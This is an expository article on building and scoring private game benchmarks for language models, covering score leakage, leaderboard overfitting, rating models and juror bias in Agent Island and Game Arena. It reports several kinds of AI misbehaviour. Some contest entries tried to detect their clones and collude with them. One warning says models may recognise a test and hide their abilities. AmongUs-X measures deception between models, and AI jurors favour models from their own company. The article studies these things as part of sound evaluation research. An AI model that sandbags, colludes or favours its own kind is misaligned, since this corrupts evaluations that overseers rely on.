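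Several participants reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. That is plausible, although the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, particularly those with uncooperative players. The organisers could have used their own baseline, which nobody had tuned to the public scenarios, to tell the two explanations apart. Any drop in its score would have measured the difference in difficulty, and a larger drop among the entries would have pointed to overfitting.

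Secret scenarios also didn't stop teams from preparing for the contest's format. Everyone knew that in resident mode an agent would mostly meet copies of itself. One entry tried to detect its clones so that it could cooperate with them, and another looked for likely colluders and changed its strategy accordingly. These entries finished 20th and 23rd on the held-out scenarios, so the approach didn't help much. It might have worked with a stronger language model.

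Another limitation is that Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, which made the harnesses harder to judge. The 14 text scenarios also cover only a small part of social life, and some participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest.

### Hidden cards and unfamiliar games

An organiser can also publish a game's general rules and hide the details that determine good play. *Cards Against Contamination* (Alrashed, Wang and Orabona, 2026) does this with TCG-Bench, a two-player trading card game. The engine is public, so anyone can see how turns, attacks and victory work, but the 30 cards used in the evaluation are private. Developers therefore can't learn from the engine which cards are worth saving or which work well together.

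The opponent in TCG-Bench is a program rather than another model. For each legal move, it simulates random games to the end, then picks the move that won most often. Simulating more games makes it stronger. The models' average win rate fell from 35.8 percent when the program simulated one game per move to 2.5 percent when it simulated 1,000. The models therefore had plenty of room to improve when Alrashed and colleagues ran the test. Changing the number of simulations also lets the same private cards test both weak and strong models.

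One experiment tested how much exposure to game data matters by giving a small open model extra training on 10,000 examples, 2,000 of them from expert play. The model's win rate rose from 16 to 30 percent. Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format rather than strategy, because the software replaces unreadable answers with random legal moves. Against a weaker opponent, more forgiving software alone raised the win rate of a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, from about 20 to 33 percent. The experiment is still a warning for private tests, because a developer can use a public engine and other cards to generate any number of practice games.

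Another approach is to build games that no model has seen and check whether models recognise them. For *OmniGameArena*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built twelve video games: seven single-player, three competitive and two cooperative. Before release, they searched the web for the games' names, rules and scoring events to make sure none already appeared there. They then showed a model screenshots and asked it to name each game and describe how the game worked.

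| Test suite | Games | Named correctly | Mechanics described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 66.7% | 100% |
| LMGame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Orak | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

This check is easy to run, and the difference is large. The 50 percent is the more interesting figure because the model can't have remembered the rules of games that had just been made, so it must have inferred them from what it saw and from similar games. A new obstacle course still resembles other obstacle courses. Building a new game stops the model from using memorised solutions but still lets it use general knowledge of the genre, which is probably what most organisers want.

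Failing to name a game doesn't prove that a model hasn't trained on it, since a model can learn to play well without associating a screenshot with a title. The result applies only to the model that Lin and colleagues tested, so organisers would need to repeat the check with each new model. If a new model names a supposedly private game that earlier models couldn't, that is good evidence of a leak.

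### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

Test material can leak even if nobody outside ever sees it, because every score contains some information about it. Suppose a hidden test has 400 yes-or-no items, and a submission has a true accuracy of 50 percent. The standard error of its score, meaning the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. If a developer makes 50 equally good submissions with independent errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the truth. The best submission will therefore appear to be about 5.6 points better than it is.

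The same calculation works for win rates, with games in place of items. The table shows by how many percentage points the best score is expected to exceed a true win rate of 50 percent.

| Equally good submissions | 100 items or games each | 400 each | 1,600 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Submissions from one developer usually resemble one another, so their errors overlap and the real excess is smaller. Rerunning the winner on the same 400 items won't remove the excess, because the winner happens to suit those items. With new items or new seeds, its score will return to 50 percent on average. This is why trying private variants on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena helps a developer even when no variant is better than the rest.

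A developer that uses each score to plan the next submission can do much more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. An attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and takes the majority answer among them for each item. Each remaining set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On the 400-item test, 50 random submissions would give a final score of about 58 percent on average, and 400 submissions would give about 71 percent. The attacker would still score 50 percent on new items.

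The attack doesn't carry over directly to games, because they have no fixed list of answers to vote on. But a developer can do something similar, more slowly, by changing a prompt and keeping the change only if the hidden score rises. The Melting Pot Contest allowed this for ten days. Teams received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and could adjust their agents in response, and those 12 then counted towards the final result.

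Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less:

1. The organiser scores each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the developer's previous best by at least a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, the organiser shows the previous best again.

The developer therefore learns almost nothing from small improvements, which are mostly luck. Under attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Real competitors should hardly notice the difference, since only a few places among the top ten changed when Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a past Kaggle competition.

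The Ladder can't remove the luck in a best-of-50 score, and Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring method can avoid errors of roughly that kind. The Ladder also assumes one account per developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that without this assumption, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Concordia Contest dealt with this problem by disqualifying people who entered more than once.

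Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout for cases where the developer has public data of the same kind as the hidden data. When the developer asks about a result, Thresholdout compares it on the two sets. If the result is about the same on both, the developer learns only that it holds up. If it differs, which suggests overfitting, the developer gets a figure with random noise added. An organiser can answer an enormous number of questions, but only a limited number that reveal overfitting. Beyond that limit, protection against overfitting is no longer guaranteed and the organiser needs new hidden data.

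For a multi-agent test, this would require drawing public and hidden scenarios at random from the same source. The Concordia scenarios wouldn't qualify, because the organisers deliberately added uncooperative players to the hidden set. Ratings are also a problem because they can change when the opponents change. It is simpler to give developers feedback only on public scenarios and to run the hidden ones once, after entries close.

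### Exposure through the developer's own API

An organiser has to tell a model about a game before the model can play it. Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, and the organiser reaches them through an API, a service that receives prompts and returns answers. To test these models, the organiser therefore has to send the private material to the companies it is meant to be kept from.

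Alrashed and colleagues keep the code for TCG-Bench's private cards on computers with no network connection, and they planned for outsiders who study the engine or search the website. But each model receives the rules and card descriptions and plays 600 games at each difficulty level, so a company that stores its API traffic would have everything it needs to reconstruct the cards. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the test is immune to leaks.

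Scenarios are harder to keep private when models from different companies play one another, because each company receives the scenario and the other players' moves. Any one of them can contaminate the test by training on its logs. Publishing the logs, as Murphy does for Agent Island, gives the same material to everyone.

An organiser can run open models on its own machines, so the scenarios never reach the companies that developed them. For other models, it can ask the company to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them, although it usually can't check. The safest course is to assume that anything sent to an API is no longer private, and to save unused scenarios for the runs that decide a ranking. If all the models play those scenarios within the same few days, none of them can have trained on the logs.

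### Rotation and retirement

Private material becomes less useful with repeated use, so an organiser needs a plan for replacing it. One workable plan is to write more scenarios than the first evaluation needs, divide them at random into batches, and use one batch per round. The organiser retires a batch after a set number of scored runs, or immediately if there are signs of a leak.

The new batch of cards may be easier or harder than the old one. Against an opponent of the same strength, Qwen3-235B won about 33 percent of games with Alrashed and colleagues' private cards but only about 19 percent with a second set that they had released to the public. If they had replaced the private set with the public one, the model would have seemed to get much worse. These figures suggest that changing the cards makes results less comparable over time, although Alrashed and colleagues argue that results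 stay comparable because the engine stays the same.

Dividing the scenarios into batches at random helps, because any difference in difficulty is then due to chance. Organisers can also run several older models on both batches and use the difference in their scores to put all results on a common scale. Open models are best for this, since a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through an API.

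### Secrecy against outside checking

Outsiders can't check a private test for faults, and faulty tests are common. OpenAI was able to find the many defects in SWE-bench Verified because the problems were public. A private game can have equally bad faults, such as a card that doesn't do what its description says, and the organiser may never notice. An organiser with a stake in one of the models could also choose scenarios that favour that model.

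Delayed publication solves much of this. After the Concordia Contest, the organisers released the scenarios, the evaluation code and the teams' submitted agents. Anyone with access to Gemma 2 can now rerun the contest or look for mistakes in it. But those scenarios are no longer private, so a later model's high score on them may reflect training. Before the test, an organiser can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When the files are released, readers can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed.

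A public companion set lets outsiders check part of a benchmark straight away. TCG-Bench has a public set of cards that follow the same general rules as its private ones. Outsiders can use it to find faults in the engine, but not in the private cards.

For material that has to stay secret for longer, an organiser can bring in trusted auditors with no stake in the models. They could read the scenarios, play some themselves, rerun a random sample of episodes, and confirm that the published results include every run. They should report what they checked and who paid them. A small group makes sense because each auditor could leak the material. Readers have to trust that group until the organiser publishes the files.

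## Scoring open-ended games with several players

Private scenarios protect a test's content, but the organiser still has to turn each episode into a score. This is easy in chess but harder when seven models have spent several rounds bargaining, making pacts and voting one another out.

Organisers can record the winner or the full finishing order, count money or points, or ask a judge. The table compares these options for a seven-player game.

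| Score | Information per episode | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | Least: one of 7 possible results | A win can come from luck or rivals' mistakes, and a close second counts the same as last place |
| Full finishing order | More: one of 5,040 possible results | Players may remove a strong rival early because it is a threat |
| Money or points | Most: an amount for every player | Luck can swamp small gaps, and a few extreme episodes can dominate the average |
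| Judge's verdict | Varies: from one winner to a mark for everyone | The judge may prefer a familiar style, or whichever answer comes first |

### Winners and finishing orders

Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, derive how precisely each kind of result measures a player's strength. Suppose that seven players are equally strong. If the organiser records only the winner, each game contributes

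1/7 × 6/7 ≈ 0.12

units of information about any one player. A full order amounts to a series of choices: the best of seven, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. It contributes

1/7 × (6/7 + 5/6 + 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.63,

which is about 5.1 times as much. Roughly 200 games with full orders would therefore be as precise as 1,000 games with winners only, provided that the order reflects strength all the way down.

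In a game with elimination votes, finishing order may not reflect ability. *Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, runs an eight-player game of this kind and rates models by their finishing order. Lechmazur notes that a model that often goes out first may have made poor alliances, or its strategy may have looked threatening. A model voted out first for being too good would then score lower than one that nobody noticed until fourth place. Giving points only to the winner wouldn't help the strong model, but it would stop the unnoticed one from scoring higher for outlasting it.

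A win also doesn't show how the winner achieved it. Mirakhor (2026) built AmongUs-X, a test based on a game with hidden impostors, to find out whether models win by deceiving one another or by other means. The software prompts agents to report their beliefs at fixed points in the discussions, which lets Mirakhor measure deception and detection separately from winning across more than 8,700 games.

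Team games add the problem of dividing credit among teammates. In Werewolf, one of the games in Kaggle's Game Arena, a few hidden werewolves play against the other villagers, and each side wins or loses together. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) says the leading models notice when players' claims don't match their votes and build consensus among teammates. But a weak model can win alongside strong teammates, so organisers need to mix the teams over many games.

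### Money and points

Scores carry more detail than finishing places because they show whether a player won narrowly or easily. But a difference in scores is useful only if it is larger than the noise. ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* gives the scores of 21 programs in an automated negotiation league, with 380 results for each program. The top two averaged 10,575 and 10,551, and each one's individual results had a standard deviation of more than 800 points. If the results were independent, chance would typically move the gap between two such averages by about 60 points, so a lead of 24 is almost no evidence that the first program is better.

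Converting each episode's scores into ranks limits the effect of a few extreme episodes but discards the margins between players. As in Vending-Bench Arena, a high total may partly reflect how the other players behaved.

### Judges

When judges decide the result, as in ZeroSumEval's debates, their own preferences enter the score.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI judges favour their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Models from each family judged pairs of written answers from all four, but no model judged its own output. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others confuses bias with quality. By that measure, Qwen seemed heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

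Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. On average, judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. The gap was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, changing the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. A judge with a stable preference and purely random errors would change its verdict at most half the time, so some judges must have been responding to the order itself. Organisers should present each pair in both orders and use judges from several families.

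The experiment used models from 2024 and written answers, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models or to games. The problem is still relevant to any game in which models vote, because the voters act as judges.

### The rules of Agent Island

Agent Island, which Murphy published in May 2026, is a game of this type. Its score depends only on who wins, but a jury of eliminated players chooses the winner. Seven models play under anonymous names, and each of the first five rounds has the same steps:

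1. In random order, each remaining player chooses another for a private conversation.
2. Each player gives a pitch to the others for staying in the game.
3. Everyone still in the game votes in secret to eliminate someone, with a written reason. The player with the most votes goes out, and a random draw settles ties.
4. All seven players, including those already out, update their notes on the game.

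After five rounds, two players remain. Each makes a final pitch, and the five eliminated players vote for the winner. To win, a player has to survive without alienating the players it helps to remove. In one published game, two players agreed in the first round not to vote for each other. The pact held until only three players were left, when one of the two voted the other out and then lost in the final.

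Murphy acknowledges that the models receive no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if something depended on the result. In an earlier funding proposal, Murphy also warned that models might realise they were in a test and hide their abilities, or choose not to manipulate others even though they could. A model may therefore get a low rating because it held back, rather than because it lacked ability. Murphy added there that fixed rules may leave out much of what agents could do in real conflicts.

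### The Plackett–Luce model

Murphy turns the list of winners into ratings with the Plackett–Luce model. Each model *i* has a strength λᵢ, a positive number. If *S* is the set of players in a game, then

P(*i* wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ∈S λⱼ,

or the player's own strength divided by the total strength at the table. With two players, this is the Bradley–Terry model behind most pairwise ratings. Doubling every strength would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between strengths matter.

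The model also covers full finishing orders. If players 1, 2, …, *m* finish in that order, its probability is

P(1, 2, …, *m*) = ∏ⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + λⱼ₊₁ + … + λₘ).

The first factor is the probability that player 1 wins, the second is the probability that player 2 beats everyone who remains, and so on. Murphy uses only the first factor and accepts that identifying the models' strengths takes longer as a result. Adding the others would not be straightforward, because the formula picks players from first place down, while the votes remove them from last place up. Another option is to run more games. An early five-player version cost about $0.67 a game. The seven-player version, with its private conversations, presumably costs more.

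### Estimating the strengths

Murphy's estimates combine the results with a prior, a distribution of plausible strengths before any games. Every model has the same prior, a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1, which has an average of 1 and 95 percent of its probability between about 0.03 and 3.7.

The calculation relies on an idea from Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*. Imagine each game as a race in which player *i*'s finishing time is random, with an average of 1/λᵢ, and the fastest player wins. With exponentially distributed times, the chances of winning are exactly those in the Plackett–Luce formula. Nobody observes the winning time, *Z*, but the strengths would be easy to update if it were known. A procedure called a Gibbs sampler therefore alternates between drawing times and drawing strengths:

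1. Set every strength to 1 and count each model's wins, *n*ᵢ.
2. For each game, draw *Z* from an exponential distribution whose rate is the sum of the seven players' current strengths.
3. For each model, draw a new strength from a Gamma distribution with shape 1 + *n*ᵢ and rate 1 + the sum of *Z* over all the games it played.
4. Record the strengths and return to step 2.

Murphy runs 2,000 rounds and discards the first 500 because they may still depend on the starting values. A model's rating is the average of its strengths in the remaining 1,500 rounds. The middle 95 percent of those strengths form its credible interval, which contains the true strength with 95 percent probability if the assumptions are right.

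The average of a Gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate. In a game between seven players of strength 1, *Z* averages 1/7, so the winner's new strength averages 2 / (1 + 1/7) = 1.75, and each loser's averages 1 / (1 + 1/7) ≈ 0.88. If the players' strengths add up to 14 instead, *Z* averages 1/14, and the figures rise to about 1.87 and 0.93. Against a stronger field, a player's strength therefore rises more after a win and falls less after a loss.

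The prior matters most for players with few results. Caron and Doucet applied the method to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. P. Jones entered one race and finished fourth, while M. Martin entered all 36 and finished 12th on average. Jones's estimated strength was far higher than Martin's without a prior, but lower with one. In Agent Island, seven models never won a game. Without the prior, the best-fitting strength for each would be zero, even for one that played only once.

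### Results from 999 games

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models, drawing seven different models at random for each game. The table shows some of the models, all of which were available by May 2026.

| Rank | Model | Strength | 95% credible interval | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 |
| 3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 |
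| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 2 |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 37 |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.34–1.30 | 90 | 11 |
| 47 | o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.00–0.57 | 30 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent. If all seven players were equally good, each would win one game in seven, which would have given GPT-5.5 about 22 wins. Against six players of strength 1, its rating implies a winning chance of

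5.64 / (5.64 + 6) ≈ 48 percent.

The ends of its credible interval correspond to win rates of 38 and 57 percent. The actual win rate was slightly below 48 percent because the other models' strengths, weighted by the number of games they played, averaged about 1.2 rather than 1. That average implies a win rate of about 44 percent, which is close to the actual rate, as expected when ratings are fitted to the same games.

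Under the model, the probability that GPT-5.5 is stronger than GPT-5.2 is 99.8 percent, and GPT-5.5 should win about 64 percent of the games that either of them wins. The order of second and third place is much less certain, with only a 66 percent probability that GPT-5.2 is stronger than GPT-5.3 Codex.

Further down the leaderboard, a rank can mean very little. Eighteen models played more than 200 games each, but fifteen played fewer than 50. GPT-5.4 Pro lost its only game, so its credible interval is almost the same as the prior, yet it ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 11 of 90. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh based on two wins in five games. A leaderboard should mark models with so few games as provisional or leave them out until they have played more.

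The credible intervals describe strengths rather than ranks. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) describes how to calculate a range for each player's rank directly, including for games that record only the winner. For GPT-5.2 Pro, that range would probably cover much of the table.

Murphy also removed some models during the study because they kept doing badly, were unreliable or cost too much, but their old games still count. A model with an unlucky start could therefore leave the pool before its results recovered, while one with a lucky start would keep playing until its rating fell to the right level. This could make some of the lowest ratings a little too low.

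### Votes for models from the same company

Murphy used the final votes to check whether jurors favour models from their own company. The analysis covers 3,601 pairings of a juror and a finalist, all from finals between models from two companies. It compares the support that a company's finalists received from its own models with the support they received from other jurors, so that general popularity is not mistaken for bias.

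| Finalist's company | Extra support from its own models (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |
| Others combined | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| All | +8.3 | 4.7 to 11.8 |

The overall effect is clear, but OpenAI is the only company whose interval excludes zero. The results for Google and xAI are too uncertain to show whether their models behave more like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

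The players' names were hidden, but that may not help much. In an experiment with medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about eight percent of the judges' bias towards their own answers. Models may prefer writing that resembles their own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own family much more easily, and that controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61 percent. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

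Related models might also form alliances more easily, and a juror's vote could then be a reward for earlier cooperation. Researchers could use the game logs to help separate these explanations, for instance by looking only at jurors who never spoke privately with either finalist.

Some of the effect might not be favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own bad answer because the question is hard, and that researchers should check whether it would choose another model's equally bad answer just as often. Murphy's analysis uses a rougher control, the average popularity for each company, so GPT-5.5 and the much weaker o3-mini share a baseline. If OpenAI's stronger finalists happened to face more OpenAI jurors, the estimate would be too high. Giving each model its own baseline would address this.

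The votes are a problem for the ratings because the Plackett–Luce model gives each player a single strength, whoever else is playing. Han and Xu trace this to Luce's choice axiom, under which the choice between two options doesn't depend on what others are present. In Agent Island, the other players become the jury. Suppose an OpenAI model meets an equally popular finalist from another company, and each of the five jurors votes independently. With a neutral jury, the OpenAI model wins half the time. If two jurors are OpenAI models and each is 15.7 percentage points more likely to support it, it wins about 62 percent of the time. In the ratings, this would look like a strength 1.6 times the other finalist's, although neither player has improved.

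OpenAI models filled 21 percent of the seats in the 999 games and won 35 percent of them. Favouritism probably explains only part of that success, because Murphy estimates that OpenAI finalists also got about 61 percent of the votes from other companies' models. But the analysis covers only the final vote, and the total advantage from favouritism could be larger if models also avoid voting out models from their own company in the five elimination votes.

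Murphy lists the missing match-up effects as a limitation and says that the voting results call the scoring model into question. The scoring model could include a term for jurors from a finalist's own company. A simpler remedy is to allow only one model per company in each game, which is practical because the pool included models from twelve companies. No finalist would then face a juror from its own company, though jurors could still prefer a familiar style in another company's model.

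## Scheduling matches and estimating ratings

Agent Island selected the seven players for each game at random. In two-player games, the organiser can choose which models meet and how often. That choice largely determines how much the test costs and how small a difference between models it can detect.

### How many games a comparison needs

Suppose model A would beat model B in 55 percent of games in the long run. The organiser wants at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference between equal models, and an 80 percent chance of detecting A's lead. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of games required is

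((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit, the 0.84 comes from the power, and the 0.05 is A's lead over an even split. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many games.

On the Elo scale, a model that wins a share *p* of its games against another is 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points ahead, so a 55 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 points.

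| True win rate | Elo lead | Games for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

At the 54 percent win rate between the top two models in CodeClash, an organiser who runs 600 matches has only about an even chance of clearly detecting the lead. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 1,200 matches.

Published tests often fall well short of these numbers. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calculates that detecting a 50-point gap takes 356 games per pairing, but its own design has 10 to 18. It instead pools 1,855 games across 28 pairings, and the resulting ratings still have a typical error of about 40 points. Mammadli and colleagues arrived at roughly 150 runs per matchup for their games.

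Testing whether a lead changes with conditions takes even more games, because the comparison involves four win rates, each with its own error. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) plans such a study for chess programs. The study needs about 1,215 games for each combination of opening and playing strength to detect an 8-point change in an opening's advantage between two strengths. Distinguishing a single win rate of 58 percent from 50 percent takes only about 300 games. The same arithmetic applies to a claim that one model's lead over another is larger in poker than in chess.

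### Game Arena

Google's competition site Kaggle launched Game Arena in August 2025. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described a system with over a hundred matches between every pair of models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later chess tournament with 40 games per pair. The top two models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, finished 28 rating points apart, but each rating had a 95 percent interval about 200 points wide. The paper notes that playing a fixed number of games per pair is inefficient, because close pairs need many more games than lopsided ones.

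*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that adjusts the match schedule as results come in. By November 2026, 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 episodes of ten games, at a cost of about $1.44 million. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Kaggle, so Google is running a contest that includes its own models.

The last column of the table compares the number of episodes with a schedule in which every pair plays the maximum number allowed.

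| Game | What players do | Episodes | Average cost per episode | Episodes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Play by the standard rules | 8,838 | $8.26 | 68.9% |
| Checkers | Capture or block the opponent's pieces | 9,470 | $6.08 | 66.7% |
| Four in a Row | Drop tokens to line up four | 15,256 | $3.62 | 72.7% |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw lines to complete boxes | 12,020 | $7.10 | 57.7% |
| Lines of Action | Join all their pieces into one group | 9,928 | $6.63 | 65.1% |
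| Poker | Play 100 hands against one opponent | 29,932 | $34.82 | 60.4% |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board without seeing the opponent's stones | 12,314 | $0.78 | 56.7% |
| Bargaining | Divide items that each values privately | 28,326 | $0.56 | 50.5% |
| Word Association | Give a teammate one-word clues | 9,612 | $0.73 | 61.5% |
| Coin Game | Collect coins with a teammate, without talking | 11,319 | $2.29 | 60.0% |

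At these prices, 780 episodes between two average models would cost about $440 in Bargaining, $6,400 in chess and $27,000 in poker. Poker made up a fifth of the episodes but 72.5 percent of the spending, because each side makes about 258 model calls per poker episode.

Programs that cost less to run can play many more games. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) rates agents trained for a card game and uses 2,000 games per pair in its final round, enough to distinguish a win rate of about 53 percent from an even one. Playing 2,000 chess games for each of the 741 pairs among 39 language models would cost around $12 million.

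### Swapping seats under the same seed

In Dark Hex, the first mover won 61.6 percent of 2,424 games. A model that always moved first would therefore seem about 82 rating points stronger than an equally good opponent. That is more than the gap between first and second place in Game Arena's overall ranking.

Game Arena's scheduler counts model A against model B and B against A as separate pairings. In games where the seat can matter, it runs both with the same random seed. In Bargaining, for example, the models swap private values for the second game. If only one of the two games has been played, the other stays in the queue even if the scheduler would otherwise stop scheduling that pair.

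The analysis can then treat the two games as a unit. When Plomecka and colleagues did this, the rating intervals narrowed by about 12 percent in Bargaining and 10 percent in poker. *Fishtest Mathematics*, a guide to testing the chess engine Stockfish, recommends a similar method that gives each pair of games one of five results, from two losses to two wins. This method takes substantially fewer resources than analysing every game separately.

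### From results to ratings

Game Arena estimates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the two-player form of Murphy's scoring model. The fit starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

γᵢ = *W*ᵢ / Σⱼ [*N*ᵢⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)],

where γᵢ is the strength of model *i*, *W*ᵢ is the number of games it has won, with a draw as half a win, and *N*ᵢⱼ is the number it has played against *j*. A model that has won more than its current strength predicts moves up, and one that has won less moves down. The fit ends when actual and predicted wins match for every model. The Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γᵢ plus a constant.

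Suppose A wins 30 of 40 games against B, and B wins 30 of 40 against C. The fitted strengths are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, so A should beat C in 90 percent of games, even if they have never played each other. Ratings draw on results against shared opponents, so a pool needs far fewer games than hundreds of separate comparisons would. The prediction fails if C's style is unusually effective against A.

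### How the scheduler picks matches

The scheduler runs about every four minutes and handles each of the ten games separately. From a Bradley–Terry fit to the results so far, it calculates its confidence that it has each pair in the right order:

*q* = Φ(|*d*| / √*V*).

Here *d* is the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths, *V* is the estimated variance of that difference, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no information, *q* is 0.5. It reaches 0.95 when *d* is 1.64 times its standard error, and 0.98 at 2.05 times.

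Every pair begins with a target of *T* episodes in each seat order. *T* is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker. The target stays the same until *q* exceeds 0.95. It then drops to

(1 − *x*³) × *T*, where *x* = (*q* − 0.95) / 0.05,

rounded down. At a confidence of 0.98, *x* is 0.6 and *x*³ is 0.216, so 78.4 percent of the target remains. If *T* is 100, the new target is 78. A pair that has already had 60 episodes gets 18 more, while one that has had 78 or more gets none.

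Because of the cube, the target falls slowly at first and quickly as confidence nears certainty. It is 99 at a confidence of 0.96 and 48 at 0.99. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again. In practice, pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6 percent of their maximum, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5 percent.

A rule like this can end a pair's matches during a lucky streak, and *q* isn't corrected for repeated checking. Plomecka and colleagues use *q* only to guide scheduling, not as a true probability. In their simulations, pairs with a confidence above 0.95 were in the right order 99.87 percent of the time. But the simulated results came from the Bradley–Terry model, so we can't tell from them what happens when that model is wrong.

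The limits on the number of episodes also don't come from a power calculation. Forty games between two models can reliably show that one is stronger only if its true win rate is at least about 72 percent, so the ranking of closely matched models depends heavily on their results against other models.

Uneven schedules can also affect the ratings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when every model had the same number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, was more consistent when the numbers were uneven. Game Arena deliberately gives models uneven numbers of episodes, from 3,739 for Gemini 4 Carbon to 10,774 for Grok 4.5.

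*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing schedulers by how quickly their rankings approach the correct one. Elo ratings were a reliable choice in the paper's experiments, and one of the Elo methods picked tasks and agents at random. An elaborate scheduler is therefore worth using only if it beats simple ones given the same amount of evaluation.

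### Savings and a replay with real games

If every pair had played its maximum number of episodes, Game Arena would have needed 384,200 episodes and $3.81 million. The scheduler cut the number of episodes by 61.7 percent and the cost by 62.2 percent.

These figures are somewhat too high because the scheduler overcounted results in the two team games, Word Association and Coin Game. Each model fills both places on its team in these games, and the scheduler recorded each result four times, once for every pairing of opposing players. This made its estimates look about twice as precise as they were, so it stopped scheduling matches for some pairs too early.

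In the other eight games, the scheduler saved 61.9 percent of episodes. If it had played every pair in the team games for the maximum number of episodes, it would still have saved 53.3 percent across all ten games. Plomecka and colleagues project that a corrected scheduler would save about 58.9 percent. The final ratings count each team episode only once.

To check whether the saving made the ranking less accurate, Plomecka and colleagues used an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. They fed the recorded results to the scheduler in 200 random orders and compared its rankings with those from a uniform schedule of the same length.

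| Result | Adaptive schedule | Uniform schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Games used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Same order for pairs within 40 points | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Runs with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical rating error, in Elo points | 36.2 | 34.1 |

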